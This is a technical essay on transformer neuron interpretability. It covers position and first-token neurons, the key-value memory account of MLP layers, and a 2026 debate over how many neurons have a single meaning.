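The choice of texts also affects what a position mean captures. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the same neuron at different positions as separate units, so each position gets its own mean. Its test sentences follow templates such as "The secretaries near the cars", in which the second word is always the subject. The mean at that position therefore includes whatever the neuron does for subjects in general and averages out what depends on the particular subject, such as whether it is singular or plural. In ordinary text, the second word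 can be almost anything, so the position mean captures only the effect of position.

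## Whether one function can describe such a neuron

Even with careful measurements, a researcher still has to put a neuron's behavior into words, and most descriptions mention only text, as in "fires on the word *weather*". A short argument suggests that this can't always work:

1. The same weights apply at every token, so each neuron is a single function of its input vector.
2. Researchers describe neurons as functions of text.
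3. The input vector also depends on the token's position and on what attention has added.
4. So a description that mentions only text can fail.

Step 1 is exactly true, but it is also true of a neuron with random weights, so it doesn't make any neuron easier to describe. Step 1 also holds for mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of a layer's neurons at each token. The component that chooses the neurons normally reads the same input vector, so one can treat a skipped neuron as outputting zero.

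Steps 2 and 3 depend on what "text" means. In a model that reads from left to right, tokens 1 to i determine the input vector at token i. They also determine the position, since i is the number of tokens so far. So if "text" means everything up to and including the current token, every neuron is a function of text and the conclusion is false.

Researchers' labels are usually narrower than that. A label such as "the word *weather*" or "legal writing" should fit a passage wherever it appears in the input. A label is a content description if inserting unrelated text at the start of the input doesn't change which of the later tokens it fits. No content description fits an oscillating neuron that fires on positions 1 to 100, 201 to 300 and so on, because inserting 100 unrelated tokens at the start makes the neuron stop firing on every later token where it fired before and start firing on all the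 others.

This neuron fires at half of all positions. If the words of a text don't depend on position, no content description can predict its firing better than chance, while a list of position ranges predicts it perfectly. For a neuron that fires only at the first token, accuracy can make a content description look much better than it is. In texts of 1,024 tokens, the description "never fires" is right at 99.9 percent of positions even though it misses every firing.

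The argument is therefore sound if "text" means content, but it shows only that some neurons need descriptions that refer to more than content. A neuron that ignores content may still do one simple thing. Extreme cases also seem to be rare. In GPT-2 medium, the 105 neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found to fire on the begin token make up about 0.1 percent of the total.

### Three ways to extend a description

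A description can also mention position, the direction the neuron reads, or what the neuron writes. The table gives each kind of description for three real neurons and an imagined one that detects the word "weather" and also fires on every first token.

| Neuron | Text and position | What it reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating neuron in OPT | A list of position ranges | A pattern in the position vectors | No clear set of words |
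| Neuron 912 in Llama 2 7B | "First token", but wrong for some texts | Attention output that comes from the token alone | Not established |
| Neuron 1417 in Llama 3.2 1B | "First token", but wrong for some inputs | Mainly a large value in channel 894 | Massive activations in a few channels |
| Imagined "weather" neuron | "Weather" anywhere, or any first token | The sum of two unrelated directions | Words that often follow "weather" |

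#### Adding position

Adding position works very well for the oscillating neuron, because its ranges don't depend on the kind of text. The function has to use a word's position in the model's input, which can differ from its position in the original document. If a developer cuts a long document at a different place, the neuron fires on different words.

The description "fires at the first token" is accurate for neuron 912 on ordinary text, but it fails on a run of one repeated token with no begin token, where the neuron can't distinguish the first copy from the others. The real trigger is something else that usually coincides with the first position.

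Neuron 1417 has a similar problem. Mao and colleagues made its layer produce massive activations by feeding it random vectors, which have no position.

The description "*weather* anywhere, or any first token" is correct for the imagined neuron. But joining enough conditions with "or" gives a correct description of any neuron, even one that responds to fifty unrelated words. An accurate description is therefore not enough to show that a neuron has a single function.

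#### Describing what the neuron reads

A description of the reading direction can also cover inputs that no text would produce, such as Mao and colleagues' random vectors. But the direction by itself is only a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 2 7B), and describing it requires finding out what normally makes a token's vector point that way.

For a position neuron in an early layer of OPT, a researcher can fairly easily compute w·p(i), the position vector's part of the neuron's input, for all 2,048 positions and plot the result. The curve won't match the neuron's firing exactly, because normalization, attention and earlier MLP layers change the vector before it reaches the neuron.

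The weights alone did not show what neuron 912's gate vector separates, so Yona and colleagues had to compare the vectors of first tokens and later tokens after the first attention layer.

Neuron 1417 has an unusually simple reading direction. Mao and colleagues' measure of how unevenly the neurons respond to an input channel can be converted into an effective number of responding neurons, from 1 if only one neuron responds to 8,192 if all respond equally. This number is 1.002 for channel 894 and about 450 for an average channel, so a large value in channel 894 acts almost entirely through neuron 1417. However, replacing this value with an ordinary one did not remove the first token's attention sink, so "reads channel 894" is probably not a complete description of the neuron.

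The imagined neuron shows why a single reading direction doesn't imply a single function. Suppose the input contains 1 unit of a "weather" direction at that word and 1 unit of an unrelated "first token" direction at the first token. A ReLU neuron can add the two directions in its input vector and use a bias of −0.5:

| Token | "Weather" part | "First token" part | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Weather" as the first token | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
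| "Weather" later in the text | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Another first token | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Another later token | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron reads one direction because the sum of two vectors is also a vector. The same would be true if the neuron added up fifty unrelated directions.

#### Describing what the neuron writes

A neuron always adds a multiple of the same output vector, whatever makes it fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap therefore describe a neuron as a steering vector that depends on context. A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to the residual stream to change a model's behavior. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons' output vectors steer models about as well as vectors from trained methods.

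This approach suits neuron 1417, whose output turns a token into an attention sink. It works less well for position neurons in OPT. Voita and colleagues found that these neurons' output vectors don't seem to favor any meaningful set of words. Later layers presumably use the vectors in some other way, but nobody seems to have traced how.

Voita and colleagues describe a neuron in the largest OPT model that detects "weather" and its variants. Its output vector favors "patterns" and "conditions" as the next word and suppresses "weather" itself. If the same neuron also fired on the first token of every text, it would favor "patterns" as the next word whatever that token was. That prediction would usually be wrong, so training should remove the first-token response.

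But in a model with massive activations, that response might do almost no harm. Suppose the neuron is in a layer after the step-up layer of Llama 2 7B and adds 0.5 to some channel. If typical values are also around 0.5, RMSNorm divides an ordinary token's vector by about 0.5 and the first token's vector by about 48, so the next layer receives about 1 from the neuron at an ordinary token and only 0.01 at the first token. The first-token contribution stays this small until the last layers cancel the massive activations, and by then it can affect little except the prediction of the second token.

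Training may therefore do little to remove unneeded first-token responses from later neurons. This is speculative, but Voita and colleagues found that the begin token causes most of the firings of many neurons in OPT. A description based on a neuron's effects could reasonably leave these firings out, but one meant to predict when the neuron fires would have to include them.

### When two triggers count as one function

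One function can describe the neurons responsible for Llama's massive activations, even though these activations occur at first tokens, at full stops and late in long runs of a repeated word. The neurons fire when the attention output resembles that of a token attending only to itself, which happens in all three cases.

The single condition is better than a list of triggers because it also predicts new cases, such as the token that became an attention sink when Li and colleagues blocked it from attending to earlier ones. The list would not have predicted this, since the token was not first, a full stop or a repeat.

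A more direct test would look for a shared cause inside the model. One could take the average difference between first tokens and other tokens at the neuron's input, remove that component from every token's vector, and check whether the neuron still fires at full stops. If it stops firing there too, both triggers depend on the same component. The "weather" neuron would stop firing at ordinary first tokens but continue to fire at "weather", so it has two separate causes. (Removing the component along the neuron's own input vector would prove nothing, because that component carries every trigger it has.)

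Triggers can also belong together because they lead to the same output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the model more likely to produce "John", both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two questions have little else in common, and an automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention "John".

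A neuron adds the same output vector every time it fires, so the vector can't be the whole criterion for whether its firings share a function. How later layers use the vector matters. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, therefore trace which earlier neurons make a neuron fire and which later ones use its output. They then sort these small circuits into groups they call modes. Two firings caused by very different texts can belong to the same mode.

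Judging a neuron by its causes and judging it by its effects can give different answers. The "John" neuron has at least two triggers but only one effect. Both answers are valid because they serve different purposes. We need to know all the triggers to predict when the neuron will fire, and its effects to predict what would happen without it.

### MLP layers as key-value memories

The best-known general account of MLP neurons describes them entirely in terms of text. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, compare the layer to a memory that stores pairs of vectors. Each neuron's input vector is a key and its output vector is the corresponding value. A classic key-value memory compares an input x with all its keys and returns a weighted sum of its values:

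softmax(x·K) V

Without biases, a plain MLP layer computes

σ(x·K) V

The only difference is that the softmax makes the weights sum to 1, while the MLP layer's nonlinearity does not. Geva and colleagues also argue that, in trained models, each key detects a pattern in the text and each value represents the words likely to follow that pattern.

#### How Geva and colleagues tested it

They studied a language model with 16 layers and 65,536 neurons, trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer, 160 in all, and computed each one's activation on every beginning of every sentence in the training data. The beginnings of "I love dogs", for example, are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". Graduate students in language processing then examined each neuron's 25 highest-activating beginnings and noted any pattern that occurred in at least three of them.

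They found at least one pattern for every neuron, with an average of 3.6 per neuron. These patterns covered 65 to 80 percent of the examples. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial, such as a neuron in the first layer that responded to text ending in "substitutes". Patterns of meaning were more common in the upper layers, where one neuron in layer 16 responded to text about television shows.

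To test the values, Geva and colleagues multiplied each output vector by the model's output embeddings, which gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. They then checked whether the top-scoring word was the one that followed the neuron's strongest example. In layers 1 to 10, it almost never was. In the upper layers, the match rate rose to 3.5 percent, compared with about 0.0004 percent for random guesses, so the values there contain some information about the next word.

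#### What the method could miss

This procedure would probably not reveal a position neuron. The examples were parts of single sentences, so most were far shorter than the 2,048-token inputs that Voita and colleagues used. A neuron that switches on at position 500 would never fire, and one that switches off there would appear always on. The students were also looking for patterns in the words, and few people would notice that the examples were all about the same length.

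The students might even have found a textual pattern where there was none. If a neuron ignores the words, its 25 strongest examples are effectively random text. Suppose that "the" makes up 6 percent of all words. The chance that at least three of the 25 examples end in "the" is then about 19 percent, and many other common words and topics could also recur. This weakens the finding that every neuron has a pattern. The high share of examples covered is better evidence. Showing the students sets of random examples would have been a useful control.

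#### The objection from position neurons

Voita and colleagues agree that the account fits some neurons. In the largest OPT model, they found 5,351 neurons that detect a particular word or its variants, and many of these favor plausible next words. For more than 80 percent of such neurons, the output vector also points away from the word that triggered them, so firing both adds information about the next word and removes information about the current one. Geva and colleagues had not considered this removal.

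They object that strong position neurons fit neither claim. These neurons respond to position regardless of the text, and their output vectors don't seem to favor a meaningful set of words.

The part about firing is well supported, because the position patterns were the same in very different kinds of text. The part about output vectors is weaker. Voita and colleagues give no measurements for it, and Geva and colleagues found almost no agreement between keys and values even for ordinary neurons in the lower layers. The lack of a clear set of words therefore distinguishes position neurons only if ordinary neurons in the same layers have one. Comparing the two kinds of neurons within each layer would settle this.

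Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the objection, but one could reply that a key matches a vector, which may represent anything, including a position. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the layer in this more general way, as computing activations from an input vector and adding up the corresponding stored vectors. On this reading, an oscillating neuron is a memory whose key matches certain position vectors.

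This reply succeeds, but every plain MLP layer fits the formula, even one with random weights, so no experiment on neurons could provide evidence against it.

Another reply keeps more of the original account by treating position as a kind of pattern. Geva and colleagues define a key's pattern as a pattern over the input up to the current token. That input has a length, so "between 100 and 200 tokens long" could count as a pattern. However, a value is supposed to represent the words that tend to follow the pattern, and hardly any words are typical after exactly 150 tokens. But texts often begin in similar ways, so a first-token neuron could in principle have a value that predicts the second word.

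The most reasonable position is that the formula describes how the layer works and the two claims about text are generalizations with exceptions. Geva and colleagues looked at 160 neurons, so they would probably not have sampled a type that makes up one neuron in a thousand, even if their method could have detected it.

### The 2026 debate over single-meaning neurons

Researchers also disagree about whether ordinary neurons have one function. Many neurons appear to respond to unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network that represents more concepts than it has neurons uses each neuron for several unrelated concepts. Many researchers have therefore studied features learned by sparse autoencoders instead of studying neurons.

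In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that most neurons are understandable as they are. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped to establish the opposite view. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B gave these estimates:

| Share of neuron poles | Description |
|---|---|
| About 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
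| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2–4% | Not yet understood |

A pole is one sign of a gated neuron's activation, so most neurons have a positive and a negative pole. A neuron that responds to legal terms with positive activations and to first tokens with negative ones has two functions, even though both its poles count as clean.

Cammarata attributes much of the remaining polysemanticity to neurons coming to respond to related inputs during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". A neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars may simply detect a V-shaped outline. In a passage that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata describes a neuron that seemed to respond to "pr", encoded web addresses and Bengali text. Once decoded and translated, the addresses and the Bengali text also turned out to be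 about "pr".

#### How strict the standard should be

According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that this standard for a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. This is hard to settle in cases like the "do it yourself" neuron, where each step resembles the one before it but the last trigger doesn't contain the letters that the neuron originally detected. If every such chain counts as one job, a single job can include very different triggers.

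Cammarata acknowledges that the numbers depend on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations the analysis includes. Restricting it to strong activations raises the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures to about 97 percent, though in small samples.

In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. In a new random sample of 500 of them, Cammarata found one main meaning for about 70 percent, according to *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The model hadn't changed, so the difference comes from better tools and a different standard, but the published figures don't separate the two.

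Hindustan Times also reports Nanda's concern that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because the neuron might do something quite different in combination with others. The ten oscillating neurons in the smallest OPT model are a real but harmless example. Even a perfect description of when each one fires would leave out how precisely they locate a token together.

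#### Evidence from what neurons do

Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues tested the same general claim more systematically on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Zeroing the weakest 92.2 percent of its expert neurons' activations raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had a single mode or one whose effect far outweighed the others, although the researchers accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

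They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, a second model distinguished passages in which a neuron fires from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Simulating the neurons' strong activations from the descriptions repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from removing the neurons. The agents could also write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

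These are demanding tests for neurons that respond to content, but they don't suit first-token neurons, which fire in every complete passage. And in a model that starts every input with the same begin token, no text can make a neuron fire more strongly at that token.

However, focusing on strong activations would still include first-token responses. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence in the top and bottom 3 percent of their activations. In a text of 1,024 tokens, the top 3 percent is about 31 tokens, which can easily include the first.

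Shone and Dunlap measured how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same time, and found this in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can do this rarely and still have many unrelated triggers, as the "John" neuron shows, so their 1 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent measure different things. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This is relevant to the key-value account, where Geva and colleagues had suggested that values in lower layers might look meaningless because those layers represent words differently.

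Arora and colleagues found that circuits, the sets of components responsible for a particular behavior, can be as small when built from neurons as when built from learned features. But they count a neuron separately at each position, so a small circuit shows only that few neurons matter at each position. The same neuron could still do different things at different positions.

#### What the debate leaves open about position

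Shone and Dunlap respond to three objections to studying neurons: that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, that representations change between layers, and that facts are spread over many neurons. Position was not the main issue in this debate, and a neuron that ignores content altogether is a different problem. In one sense, such a neuron is very clean, since "positions 1 to 100" describes it precisely. But a tool that only compares texts would find nothing in common among the neuron's examples and might count it among the few percent not yet understood.

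Random samples also contain very few such neurons. If begin-token neurons are as common in GPT-2 XL as in GPT-2 medium, random samples of 500 neurons would contain an average of about 0.5 of them, and more than half of such samples would contain none. The overall percentages would therefore look the same whether or not these neurons have a single function. To find out, researchers would have to select neurons that respond to position or to the first token, and test descriptions such as "attends only to itself" alongside descriptions of the text.
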